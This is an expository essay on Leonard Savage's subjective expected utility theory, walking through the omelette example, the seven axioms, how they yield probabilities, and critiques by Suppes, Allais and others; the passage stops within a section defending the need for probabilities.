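# Subjective expected utility and the demand that every state of the world have a probability

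## Acts, states and consequences: how a decision is described

Subjective expected utility theory, used by economists, statisticians and philosophers, describes how a rational person chooses when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. In the theory, she has a probability for each event that matters to the choice, and a number, its utility, for how much she values each possible result. She picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by the probabilities. The probabilities are subjective because they are her own, and another reasonable person may hold different ones.

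The American statistician Leonard Savage developed the best-known version of subjective expected utility theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972; first published in 1954) took only a person's preferences among options as given. He proved that anyone whose preferences obey seven axioms chooses as if she had definite probabilities and utilities and maximized the probability-weighted average of the utilities. Decision theorists still disagree about whether everyone should obey those axioms in every situation, and much of the disagreement stems from how Savage described a decision.

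### The omelette

In Savage's own example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you have offered to finish the omelette. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl and will go to waste if you do not use it now. You can break it straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer to look at it first, or throw it away unbroken.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
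|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The two columns are the states of the world. A state is a description of how things might be that determines what each available act would lead to. In Savage's words, it leaves "no relevant aspect undescribed". The states can omit the egg's weight and colour because neither affects the breakfast. Briggs (2014), in *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, adds that the person has no direct control over which state holds, and that exactly one of them does. The list of states must therefore cover every possibility without overlap, which is easy to do for a single egg.

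An event is a set of states. A single egg gives few interesting events, so Savage also considered a carton of twelve eggs, each either good or rotten. The carton has 2¹², or 4,096, possible states. The event that exactly one egg is rotten contains twelve of them. The event that at least one egg is rotten contains 4,095, every state except the one in which all twelve eggs are good.

A consequence is what the decision maker ends up with. Savage included anything the person cared about, such as money, health, the approval of friends or the will of God. But he did not count something as a consequence if its value to the person still depended on the state of the world. Suppose someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. Buying the racket is an act, but owning it is not a consequence, because its value to her depends on whether the picnic turns out to be near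 water. The consequences of her choice are things like a swim with friends, or an afternoon on a shadeless beach with a racket and nobody to play with.

An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. In the theory, breaking the egg into the bowl is the act that assigns a six-egg omelette to the state "good" and no omelette to the state "rotten". Savage saw no point in distinguishing two acts that had the same consequence in every state. He also treated a chain of decisions as a single choice of plan. If a spoiled omelette would leave you wondering what to eat instead, then "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong" is one act, and "break it into the bowl, and go to a restaurant if that goes wrong" is another.

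One objection is that the cook may not know what an act would lead to, even given the state. For example, he may not know whether one bad egg would ruin an omelette of six. Savage's reply was to divide the states further. There are then four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether one rotten egg ruins the omelette, and the table includes a cell in which a rotten egg goes into the bowl and the omelette survives. Savage thought it obvious that this method works in general, though he allowed that a thorough analysis might not be trivial. Any doubt the cook can put into words can be used to divide the states again, but it is much less clear how the method could deal with a doubt that has not occurred to anybody.

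### Expected utility

Once the table is complete, the theory ranks the acts by a formula. Let the events E₁ to Eₙ divide up the states so that exactly one of these events occurs, and let fᵢ be the consequence of act f if Eᵢ occurs. Then

EU(f) = P(E₁)·u(f₁) + P(E₂)·u(f₂) + … + P(Eₙ)·u(fₙ)

where P is the person's probability and u her utility. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over the whole list, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities.

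The formula averages utility rather than money, for a reason the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli gave in the eighteenth century. He imagined a pauper with a lottery ticket that is equally likely to bring 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average winnings are 10,000 ducats, yet the pauper could reasonably sell the ticket for 9,000. To someone with nothing, the first few thousand ducats matter more than the next few thousand, and a utility function can represent that difference while a sum of money cannot.

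The next table gives illustrative utilities for the cook, and p is her probability that the egg is good. Washing a saucer and wasting a good egg each lower her utility by one unit.

| Act | Utility if good | Utility if rotten | Expected utility | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 10 | 0 | 10p | p is above 6/7 |
| Saucer | 9 | 6 | 6 + 3p | p is between 1/4 and 6/7 |
| Throw away | 6 | 7 | 7 − p | p is below 1/4 |

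The saucer row is 9p + 6(1 − p), which simplifies to 6 + 3p, and the other rows are calculated in the same way. Throwing the egg away beats the saucer when 7 − p > 6 + 3p, which means p is less than 1/4. The bowl beats the saucer when 10p > 6 + 3p, which means p is greater than 6/7, or about 0.86. The bowl and throwing the egg away are equal at p = 7/11, but the saucer is better than either there. At p = 1/4 and p = 6/7, two acts tie for best.

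The thresholds depend on the utilities. If the cook hated washing up so much that a dirty saucer lowered her utility by four units instead of one, the saucer would never be the best act, and she would switch directly from the bin to the bowl as p passed 7/11. But the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, much as they are on a thermometer. Doubling all six utilities and adding five to each leaves every threshold unchanged. Savage proved that two utility functions that fit the same person's preferences can differ only in their zero and unit.

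The cook often does not need to know p precisely. One cook may think the egg is good with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.8, and both should use the saucer. A cook who has no number in mind, and would say only that the egg is probably good but that she is not sure, may know enough to choose. A small error near a threshold also makes little difference. If p is 0.9 and she uses the saucer, she gets an expected 8.7 instead of the 9 she would get with the bowl. Her uncertainty about p becomes a problem when it is wide and straddles a threshold. If she can say only that p lies somewhere between 0.7 and 0.95, the saucer is better at one end of the range and the bowl at the other, and she cannot use the formula to choose between them until she settles on a figure.

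Inferring beliefs from choices is similarly imprecise. An onlooker who knows the cook's utilities and sees her take down a saucer can tell only that her p is between 1/4 and 6/7. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, point out that with only finitely many events, a person's preferences will usually constrain her probabilities and utilities without fixing them. Exact numbers require preferences over a far richer set of acts than the cook's options in the kitchen. Gaifman and Liu also remark that a real cook forms her preference by thinking about how likely the egg is to be good and how much she minds a dirty saucer. Savage's proof instead derives the probability and the utility from the preference, which is why its conclusion has the form "as if".

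### Three meanings of probability

So far p has been a number without an interpretation. Almost everyone agrees on the arithmetic of probability, as Savage noted, but they disagree about what the numbers describe. The economist Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, distinguishes objective, subjective and logical probability, a division close to one Savage had drawn.

Objective probability is a long-run frequency. If one egg in fifty from a certain farm is rotten, year after year, the objective probability of a rotten egg from that farm is 1/50. Probability in this sense applies to events that repeat. Savage pointed out that, on a strict frequency view, the probability that a particular proposition is true is either meaningless or is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who holds this view cannot say, in the mathematical sense of the word, that it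 is very improbable, though possible, that France will become a monarchy within ten years. Savage considered this a defect because people have to act on single cases all the time.

Subjective probability is a degree of confidence that an observer can infer from a person's choices. Savage distrusted simply asking people how confident they were, because he wanted a theory of action and their answers might have nothing to do with how they would act. He proposed offering them a bet instead. Suppose a man has just taken a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox. We offer him a dollar if the egg he picks is good, and promise to replace both eggs with sound ones whatever happens, so that his breakfast doesn't depend on which eggs are good. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it at least as likely to be good as the white one. Savage thought that people checking their own opinions for consistency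 need only ask themselves what they *would* do.

This procedure does not ensure that the man's opinion is sensible. Binmore gives the example of a gambler who feels lucky at roulette and bets accordingly. Her subjective probabilities may differ from the wheel's known frequencies, but she satisfies the axioms if her bets are consistent with one another. Savage's axioms also imply that a person can determine, to any number of decimal places, her probability that the next president will be a Democrat. Savage acknowledged that this was a difficulty, since he could determine such a probability only roughly.

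Logical probability is the degree of belief that the available evidence warrants, so it would be the same for everyone with the same evidence. John Maynard Keynes, in 1921, and later the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to build such a theory. If they had succeeded, a cook who knew the age of the egg and the temperature of the larder could in principle work out the one correct value of p. Savage did not think anyone had succeeded and suspected that nobody would. Binmore is also sceptical, at least of any version that must express all rational belief as a single probability measure. He also thinks that many modern authors switch between two of these senses of probability. They take Savage's theorem, which is about subjective probability, and treat the resulting numbers as the beliefs that reason requires.

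Savage derived probability and utility together, whereas earlier writers had mostly assumed one to derive the other. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) traces two lines of work that led to him. In the first, Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in a 1937 paper independently proposed inferring a person's beliefs from bets. Suppose a man must name a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens, and his opponent may then either sell him the ticket or buy it from him at that price. If his probability for the event is 1/4, he expects to lose $15 by naming $10, because the opponent will buy, or by naming $40, because the opponent will sell. He avoids an expected loss only by naming $25, so his price reveals his belief. The method assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to him as the last, which is reasonable only for small stakes. Ramsey's own scheme was more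 ambitious, and Gaifman and Liu credit him with a way of recovering utilities as well as beliefs from choices. In the second line, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory took probabilities as given, as they are in a casino, and showed that a person with consistent preferences among such gambles acts as if she were maximizing expected utility. Savage's derivation relied on neither monetary payoffs nor given probabilities.

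His result therefore appears to apply to horse races and elections as readily as to dice. Savage meant it only for what he called small worlds, which are roughly problems that a person can look over in full before she acts. According to Binmore, many of Savage's successors have dropped this restriction, and "Bayesianism" now means the doctrine that the axioms hold everywhere. The egg example fits that doctrine, because two columns cover everything that could matter. But people also have to make decisions that depend on what scientists will discover, or on what will happen in a financial crisis unlike any before, and in such cases it may be impossible to say what the columns are. Must a rational person have a probability for every possibility that bears on her choice, even when no one can list the possibilities?

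## How Savage's axioms give every event a probability

When a person can list the states, Savage's theorem shows that if her preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms, numbered P1 to P7, she chooses as if she had a probability for every event. None of the axioms refers to probability.

We write f ≽ g when the agent likes act f at least as much as act g, f ≻ g when she prefers f to g, and f ∼ g when she is indifferent between them. If E is an event, fEh is the act that has the consequences of f when E happens and those of h when it does not. A consequence x can also stand for the act that brings x whatever happens.

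### The seven axioms

P1 is the assumption that she can put all acts in a single order.

f ≽ g or g ≽ f (or both); and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.

Savage's first axiom requires preferences to be complete, meaning that any two acts can be compared, and transitive. Transitivity means, for example, that a hot man who prefers a swim to a shower, and a shower to a glass of beer, also prefers the swim to the beer. Savage wrote that when he caught himself with circular preferences, he felt much the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs. A whole ranking is hard to observe, because once the man has had his swim, a choice between the shower and the beer may no longer show how he ranked them when he was hot. W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man could rank all three, after which the experimenter would draw two by lot and give him the one he ranked higher.

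P2 is the sure-thing principle. A preference between two acts does not depend on states in which they have the same consequence.

fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEk ≽ gEk.

Pawitan and Lee illustrate P2 with a race between three horses. Suppose you prefer a ticket that pays $100 if horse A wins to one that pays $100 if horse B wins. P2 requires you to still prefer the first ticket if the bookmaker adds a $100 payout to both in case horse C wins. Savage introduced the idea with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and so buys it without knowing. Pawitan and Lee point out that this story fits P2 loosely, since the businessman compares two acts and P2 links preferences between two pairs of acts. P2 also lets us define preference "given E". We say that f ≽ g given E when fEh ≽ gEh, whichever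 h we use. Someone who is indifferent between all acts given E is treating E as virtually impossible, and Savage calls such an event null.

P3 is that learning of an event does not change how she ranks consequences. For any event E that is not null,

x ≽ y if and only if xEh ≽ yEh.

Under one of Savage's axioms, someone who prefers $100 to $50 will also prefer a ticket that pays $100 if it rains to one that pays $50 if it rains. Pawitan and Lee note that the axiom can fail if money is worth less to her when she is ill. In that case, Savage would include her health in the description of the consequence.

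P4 is that the event she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. If x ≻ y and w ≻ z, then

xAy ≽ xBy if and only if wAz ≽ wBz.

The man with the two eggs who staked his chance of a dollar on the brown one would also stake his chance of a penny on it. Savage admitted that a real person might think harder about a dollar than about a penny. He chose to pretend that thinking takes no effort, because he suspected that treating thinking as another act to decide on would lead to an endless regress.

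P5 requires only that she prefer some consequence x to another consequence y (x ≻ y), for example winning a dollar to winning nothing.

P6 is a continuity condition. Roughly, no consequence is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it always matters. If f ≻ g, and x is any consequence, then it is possible to divide the states into finitely many events E₁ to Eₙ so that, for every i,

xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg.

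Suppose a woman prefers a job in Rome to a job in Paris. She still prefers the Rome job even if taking it means she will die should a coin land heads forty times in a row. Savage used a coin like this to defend the axiom. He added that she need not think the coin is fair, as long as she can toss it enough times to make every particular sequence sufficiently unlikely.

P7 concerns acts with infinitely many possible consequences. If, given E, she likes every possible consequence of the act g at least as much as the act f, then, given E, she likes g at least as much as f.

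Suppose that, given an event E, a person weakly prefers getting the outcome g(s) for certain to the act f, for every state s in E. Then the person also weakly prefers the act g to f given E. The same holds with both preferences reversed.

Under P7, someone who would swap her raffle ticket for any prize in a second raffle, where every ticket wins, would also swap it for a ticket in that raffle. P1 to P6 are enough for acts with finitely many consequences. Pawitan and Lee remark that adding P7 makes P3 redundant.

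### From bets to an ordering of events

Take two consequences x and y with x ≻ y, say $100 and nothing. P5 guarantees that there is such a pair. A bet on event A is then the act xAy, which pays $100 if A happens and nothing otherwise. By P1 she can rank any two bets, so we can define

A is at least as likely as B when xAy ≽ xBy.

This definition works only because P4 makes the order of the events the same for every prize. Without P4, she might bet on A rather than B for $100 and on B rather than A for $200.

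The other axioms make this order behave as an order of probabilities should. P1 makes it complete and transitive. By P3, no event is less likely than the impossible event, because adding a chance of $100 never makes a bet worse. By P5, the event that contains every state is more likely than the impossible one. P2 gives the most important property. Let C be an event that overlaps neither A nor B. Then

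A is at least as likely as B if and only if (A or C) is at least as likely as (B or C).

A bet on "A or C" and a bet on "B or C" both pay $100 if C happens. If we change that common payment to nothing, we are left with a bet on A and a bet on B, and by P2 the change cannot affect which bet a person prefers. In Savage's terms, offering her a consolation prize if C happens should not change her guess between A and B.

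Bruno de Finetti had already proposed these properties as axioms for "at least as likely as". It is natural to hope that any order with these properties matches some assignment of numbers, but that is not so. Gaifman and Liu mention a counterexample that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg published in 1959, with only five states. The trouble arises in an order like this one, with the states numbered 1 to 5:

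- {1, 3} is less likely than {4}
- {1, 4} is less likely than {2, 3}
- {3, 4} is less likely than {1, 5}
- {2, 5} is less likely than {1, 3, 4}

The remaining comparisons can be filled in without breaking any of de Finetti's conditions. But if the states had probabilities, adding up the four lines would give the same total on both sides, because states 1, 3 and 4 each occur twice on each side and states 2 and 5 once. This is a contradiction, since the left side is smaller in every line. So no probabilities could represent the opinions of a person with this order about which events are likelier, even though those opinions look consistent.

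### From the ordering to a number

P6 excludes such cases. Applied to bets, it implies that if B is less likely than C, we can divide the set of states into pieces so small that adding any one of them to B still leaves B less likely than C. From this Savage proved that the whole set of states divides into 2, 4, 8, 16 or any larger number of equally likely events, which are easiest to picture as sequences of tosses of a fair coin.

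Three tosses of a fair coin can produce eight equally likely sequences of heads and tails. We ask a person to compare a $100 bet on rain tomorrow with a $100 bet on one named sequence, then with a $100 bet on either of two named sequences, and so on. Suppose she prefers the bet on rain to a bet on three sequences, and prefers a bet on four sequences to the bet on rain. Her probability for rain must then be between 3/8 and 4/8. Repeating the questions with more tosses narrows this range.

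| Tosses | Equally likely sequences | The bet on rain falls between | So P(rain) is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 and 4 sequences | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 and 7 | 0.375 and 0.4375 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 and 13 | 0.375 and 0.4063 |
| 6 | 64 | 25 and 26 | 0.3906 and 0.4063 |
| 7 | 128 | 51 and 52 | 0.3984 and 0.4063 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 409 and 410 | 0.3994 and 0.4004 |

Each further toss halves the width of the interval, and each interval lies inside the one before. Only one number is in all of them, and in this example it is 0.4. As Denti (2015), in *Subjective Expected Utility*, writes it, if k(n) is the smallest number of sequences of n tosses that is more likely than A, then

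P(A) = the limit of k(n)/2ⁿ as n grows.

The probabilities also add up correctly. Suppose snow and rain cannot happen together, and she ranks a bet on snow equal to a bet on about 205 of the 1,024 sequences. By P2, she must then rank a bet on "rain or snow" equal to a bet on about 410 + 205 = 615 of them, so the probability of rain or snow is about 0.6.

The coin is only an illustration, and Savage had to find the equally likely events in his proof without one. He cut an event into two main pieces and a remainder, chosen so that either main piece together with the remainder is at least as likely as the other main piece. He then shared out part of the remainder between the main pieces, leaving a new remainder no more likely than the part he had shared out. Repeating this makes the remainder as unlikely as one wishes, but it may never disappear. To get two exact halves, Savage therefore had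 to join infinitely many pieces and treat the result as an event.

Every row of the table relies on completeness. When we ask the person whether she would rather bet on rain or on 409 of the 1,024 sequences, P1 allows her to prefer the rain bet, prefer the coin bet, or like them equally, but not to answer "I cannot say."

Suppose she is sure that she prefers the rain bet to a bet on 300 sequences, and sure that she prefers a bet on 500 to the rain bet, but honestly does not know her preference for any number in between. Her answers then confine the probability of rain to a range from about 0.29 to 0.49, and tossing the coin more often will not make the range much narrower. We cannot record her uncertainty as indifference. If she were indifferent between the rain bet and a bet on 350 sequences, and also between the rain bet and a bet on 450, then by transitivity she would be indifferent between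 350 sequences and 450. But the 450 can include all of the 350 and a hundred more, so she plainly prefers them. Savage himself suggested that an arbitrarily small bonus would sway a truly indifferent person, but adding a penny to the rain bet might not help her decide at all.

Savage considered allowing some acts to be incomparable, which he thought would express the feeling of indecision. He guessed that the idea would be "a blind alley", losing much power for little gain in realism, but he said that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question. Others have since explored it, and their theories give an event a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

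### Utility, and the theorem in full

Once every event has a probability, an act with finitely many consequences amounts to a lottery. If the egg is good with probability 0.8, for instance, breaking it into the bowl is a lottery with a 0.8 chance of a six-egg omelette and a 0.2 chance of no omelette. In Denti's account of the remaining steps, Savage shows that the person is indifferent between any two acts that give the same lottery, and that for every possible lottery there is an act that gives it. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which starts from known probabilities, then supplies the utilities.

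A probability can measure how much the cook values something. Let a six-egg omelette have utility 10 and no omelette utility 0. Suppose she is indifferent between a five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash and a bet that gives her the six-egg omelette with probability 0.6 and no omelette otherwise. The five-egg omelette with the saucer then has utility 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Pawitan and Lee state the full result as follows. Preferences obey P1 to P7 if and only if there are a probability P on the events and a bounded utility u on the consequences such that

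f ≽ g if and only if the expected utility of f is at least that of g.

There is only one such P. It is finitely additive, which means that the probabilities of any finite number of incompatible events add up. Most of modern probability theory also assumes countable additivity, which extends this to infinite sequences of incompatible events. Savage knew of no argument that a reasonable person's opinions must have this stronger property. He thought it natural, for example, to regard all the positive whole numbers as equally likely. Countable additivity makes that impossible, because the total would be infinite if each number had the same positive probability and zero if each had probability zero. With finite additivity, each number can have probability zero while the whole set has probability one.

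Pawitan and Lee cite a 1984 result of Schervish and colleagues that if probabilities are only finitely additive, an event's probability can lie outside the range of its conditional probabilities. A person can be sure that tomorrow's news will leave the probability of E above some figure, whatever the news turns out to be, and still hold a probability below that figure today. Adding a continuity axiom, which Villegas proposed in 1964, rules this out by making the probability countably additive.

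### Probabilities for events and for states

Savage's theorem gives every event a probability, but the probability of each single state is zero. This is because P6 implies that for any event A and any fraction between 0 and 1, some event inside A has exactly that fraction of A's probability. If a single state had probability 0.1, it would have to contain an event with probability 0.05. But the only events it contains are itself and the empty set, so its probability must be zero.

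It follows that there must be infinitely many states. With finitely many, the probabilities would add up to zero instead of one, so, as Denti notes, Savage's theory does not apply to a finite set of states. Strictly speaking, then, it does not apply to the omelette table, which has only two. To make it apply, we have to describe the world in more detail, for example by adding the results of an infinite series of coin tosses. "The egg is good" then becomes an event containing infinitely many states, one for each possible sequence of results. Its probability can be 0.8 even though each of those states has probability zero.

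An event can have probability zero and still be logically possible. In Savage's example, a marksman fires at a wall, and one exact mathematical point on the bullet could hit one exact mathematical line on the wall, though the probability of this is zero. The mathematician Bernard Koopman held that such a hit was still more probable than a contradiction, such as the bullet's landing nowhere at all, but P6 requires the person to treat the two as equally likely. Savage did not think much depended on this, since nobody bets on ideal points and lines, and a real dot has some positive chance of hitting a real band.

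The substantial demand in Savage's theory is that every *event* have a probability, including events such as "the next president will be a Democrat" or "this technology will fail within ten years". The demand that every state of the world have one, taken literally, is trivial in the theory.

### Anscombe and Aumann: a number for every state

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a version of the theory with finitely many states, each with its own probability. They achieved this by assuming from the start that the person can also gamble at known odds. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* describes their model as combining a horse race, where the probabilities are subjective, with a roulette wheel, where everyone knows them. An act in this model assigns each state a lottery instead of a single consequence, for example a 30% chance of $100 if horse A wins and a 50% chance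 if it loses.

Acts of this kind can be mixed. If α is a number between 0 and 1, then αf + (1 − α)g is the act that, in each state, gives the lottery from f with chance α and the lottery from g with chance 1 − α. There are five axioms:

- Preference is complete and transitive, as in P1.
- Independence: f ≽ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≽ αg + (1 − α)h, for any act h and any α above 0.
- Continuity: if f ≻ g ≻ h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of f and h is worse.
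- Monotonicity: if in every state she likes the lottery from f at least as much as the lottery from g, then f ≽ g.
- She is not indifferent between all acts.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a probability P(s) for each state s and a utility u, not the same for every consequence, such that she ranks acts by

V(f) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × (the expected utility of the lottery f(s)).

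P is unique, and u is unique apart from its zero and unit.

We can find the probability a person gives to a state through a single series of comparisons. The cook chooses between two tickets. One pays $100 if the egg is good, and the other pays $100 if a roulette wheel comes up a winner, which has a known chance q whether or not the egg is good. She prefers the egg ticket at q = 0.5 and the roulette ticket at q = 0.9, and she is indifferent at q = 0.8. If we set the utility of $100 at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0, the egg ticket has an expected utility of P(good) and the roulette ticket has an expected utility of q. These are equal when she is indifferent, so her probability that the egg is good is 0.8.

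The axioms also imply that the numbers for different states add up to one. Suppose that in a race between horses A, B and C she matches the three horse tickets to roulette tickets with chances a, b and c. If she then gets a one-third chance of each horse ticket, she has a one-third chance of $100 whichever horse wins, and one of them must win. By independence she may replace each horse ticket with the roulette ticket she matched to it, which gives her a chance of (a + b + c)/3 of winning $100. She must value the two gambles equally, so a + b + c = 1.

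This proof is much shorter than Savage's, and it needs neither infinitely many states nor ever finer partitions. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, report that most economists who now develop theories of ambiguity work in this framework. But it starts with probabilities that everybody accepts, whereas Savage wanted to derive probabilities. Completeness plays the same role as before, because the cook must be able to rank the egg ticket against the roulette ticket for every q between 0 and 1.

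### Axioms of reason and assumptions about the world

Savage's proof relies on P1 to P7 and on two things he took for granted, that every function from states to consequences is an act and that the person has preferences over all of these acts. The omelette table contains six different consequences and two states, which gives 6², or 36, functions. The cook can perform only three of them. One of the other 33 brings a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and no omelette if it is good.

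Six of the 36 are constant acts, which bring the same consequence in every state. Savage needs them because he defines a preference between two consequences as a preference between the acts that guarantee them. One constant act guarantees a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. In *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, Suppes (1956) could not imagine any behaviour that would persuade him that somebody had chosen this act. He thought it more reasonable to treat a preference between constant acts as a direct judgement of how good their consequences are. This is awkward for Savage because he wanted to rely on choices.

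Savage's remaining assumption is that the sets of states that count as events form a σ-algebra. This means that if every set in an infinite sequence is an event, then so is the set of all states that belong to at least one of them. This allowed him to join infinitely many pieces when he cut an event in half. He admitted that it might look peculiar to insist on infinite unions when his probabilities need only add up for finite ones, but he saw no way to do without them.

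Gaifman and Liu showed that the proof doesn't require countable unions of events to be events. They assumed only that finite unions and complements of events are events, and still derived a unique probability that agrees with the person's ordering. Instead of dividing events exactly in half, they used large trees of approximate divisions and made all the remainders small at the same time. Under their weaker assumption, every event still contains another with as close to half its probability as one likes, but perhaps none with exactly half. They also constructed a model that obeys P1 to P6 in which no event has a probability of exactly 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 or any other such fraction, so no event in it can represent a fair coin landing heads. Abdellaoui and Wakker credit Igor Kopylov with showing in 2007 that Savage's analysis works without a σ-algebra, and they give a simpler proof.

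Gaifman and Liu also reduced the constant acts to two, one better than the other, but their approach covers only acts with finitely many consequences. Let the better constant act have utility 1 and the worse one utility 0. To find the utility of a six-egg omelette, they consider an act that brings the omelette if the egg is good, which has probability 0.8, and the worse consequence otherwise. The cook therefore doesn't have to imagine making the omelette with a rotten egg. Suppose she finds this act exactly as good as receiving the better consequence on an event of probability 0.4 and the worse one otherwise. Then the omelette's utility u satisfies 0.8 × u = 0.4, so u = 0.5.

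Abdellaoui and Wakker weakened P6 by replacing it with two conditions. The first rules out any infinite sequence of non-overlapping, equally likely events that are not null. The second says that if an act is worse than a rival act, but improving it throughout some event B makes it better, then improving it on some part of B makes the two acts equally good. Some finite sets of states satisfy both conditions, such as n equally likely states with two consequences, where each state has probability 1/n.

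Suppes (1974) argued in *The Measurement of Belief* that many of these assumptions have nothing to do with being rational. He distinguished axioms of rationality from structure axioms, which mostly assert that something exists, and he counted P5 and P6 as structure axioms. His example is a distributor who must order bread the night before he sells it. An order of 700 loaves earns him $21 in any weather. An order of 800 earns $19 if it rains and $24 if it does not, and an order of 900 earns $17 if it rains and $26.50 if it does not. There are only two states and three acts, so P6 is false of his situation. Suppose he cares only about average profit. If he orders 800 loaves, we can infer that his probability of rain is between 5/9 and 3/5. If he orders 900, we can infer only that it is no more than 5/9. Suppes was reluctant to call the man irrational merely for having too few options.

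The distributor could toss a coin to get more states, but Suppes did not think that reason required him to. He gave the example of a patient deciding whether to have major surgery, with some chance of dying from it. He thought it very unlikely that considering long sequences of coin tosses would help the patient. He also proposed a test for whether an axiom is purely a matter of rationality. If it is, and it holds for a set of states, it should still hold when we consider only some of them. P6 fails this test because without the coin tosses there are not enough states to divide.

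Suppes also considered a person who has only a limited stock of standard events with known probabilities. He showed that with n equally likely standard events, every other event has a lower and an upper probability that differ by at most 1/n. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, so they could place the probability of rain between 409/1,024 and 410/1,024. Suppes thought it would then make no sense to ask for a more precise figure.

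This result suggests that the objection to P6 matters less than it first appears to. Anyone who can rank a bet on rain against every bet on ten tosses has a probability for rain that is precise enough for almost any purpose. Suppes's intervals are narrow because he kept the assumption that a person can rank any two events. The person who could not choose between a bet on rain and a bet on anything from 300 to 500 sequences would violate that assumption, so her interval would not be narrow.

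Suppes counted completeness as an axiom of rationality. It passes his test, since somebody who can rank all bets can rank any smaller collection of them. But he acknowledged that passing was not sufficient, and he also offered a stricter criterion, that an axiom of pure rationality must follow from the existence of the numerical probabilities and utilities that the theory is meant to produce. Completeness meets this criterion too, because any two numbers can be compared. But that probably wouldn't persuade someone who doubts that a rational person must have such numbers.

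### Where the derivation can be broken

A critic can accept the mathematics and still reject the conclusion by denying one of the premises. Completeness is the most open to challenge, because without it the comparisons with the coin may only narrow an event's probability to a range instead of a single number.

Without the sure-thing principle there may be no additive probability at all. A person could rather bet on A than on B, and yet rather bet on "B or C" than on "A or C", and no probabilities fit both preferences. The French economist Maurice Allais showed in the early 1950s that people readily violate the principle even when they know the odds. Pawitan and Lee present his example as a lottery with a hundred tickets:

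| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| II | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| III | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| IV | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Most people prefer I to II, because they do not want to risk a certain half-million, and also prefer IV to III. But bets I and II pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do III and IV. On the other eleven tickets, I is identical to III, and II to IV. By P2, anyone who prefers I to II must therefore prefer III to IV. Savage at first made the same choices as most people. When he noticed the conflict, he changed his mind about III and IV and said he had corrected an error. Pawitan and Lee observe that P2 gave him no reason to change that preference rather than the one between I and II. A critic can add that it gave him no reason to change either preference, unless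 he already trusted the principle more than his judgement of the bets.

Critics also object that the person must have preferences among a vast number of acts she will never be offered, including some that nobody could perform. Gaifman and Liu weakened this requirement but did not remove it. Without it, her choices would usually fit many different probabilities, as the cook's and the bread distributor's do.

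Finally, the derivation starts from a fixed list of states, and none of the axioms helps to draw it up. If something not on the list happens, the acts have no consequence there, and P assigns it no probability, not even zero. For example, the omelette table has no column for a hard-boiled sixth egg.

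## The case for a probability everywhere

A critic of Savage's conclusion has to deny one of his premises. According to Pawitan and Lee, the British statistician Dennis Lindley, a leading defender of subjective probability, therefore demanded that statisticians who refuse to use subjective probabilities name the axioms they find unacceptable.

Defenders of the theory offer it as a standard, so pointing out that people often break the axioms does not answer Lindley. Savage compared the theory to logic, which nobody abandons because people reason badly. He wanted the axioms mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". Zappia (2021), *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, quotes a similar remark by Bruno de Finetti, who wrote that probability theory is about coherent behaviour and that it is "inessential" that people are only more or less coherent.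 In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it as a condition of consistency for people who act to maximize expected utility.

Why should anyone accept this standard? Its defenders have four main arguments, and the simplest is that people have to act.

### Acting without a stated probability

In his 1926 essay, Ramsey remarked that we are betting all our lives. A man who walks to the station is betting that a train will run, and if he doubted it enough he would stay at home. The cook with the sixth egg is also betting. She may say she has no idea whether it is good, but she must still do something with it, and leaving it on the counter wastes it. With the utilities given earlier, if she breaks it straight into the bowl, she acts like someone who thinks it is at least 6/7 likely to be good.

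*The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) includes a lecture in which Savage made the corresponding point to statisticians in London in 1959. He argued, in reply to statisticians' talk of letting the data speak for themselves, that data can show us only how to change our opinions, so a conclusion also depends on the opinions we held before. He thought this "inescapable", and he held that to have an opinion is to have odds at which one would bet.

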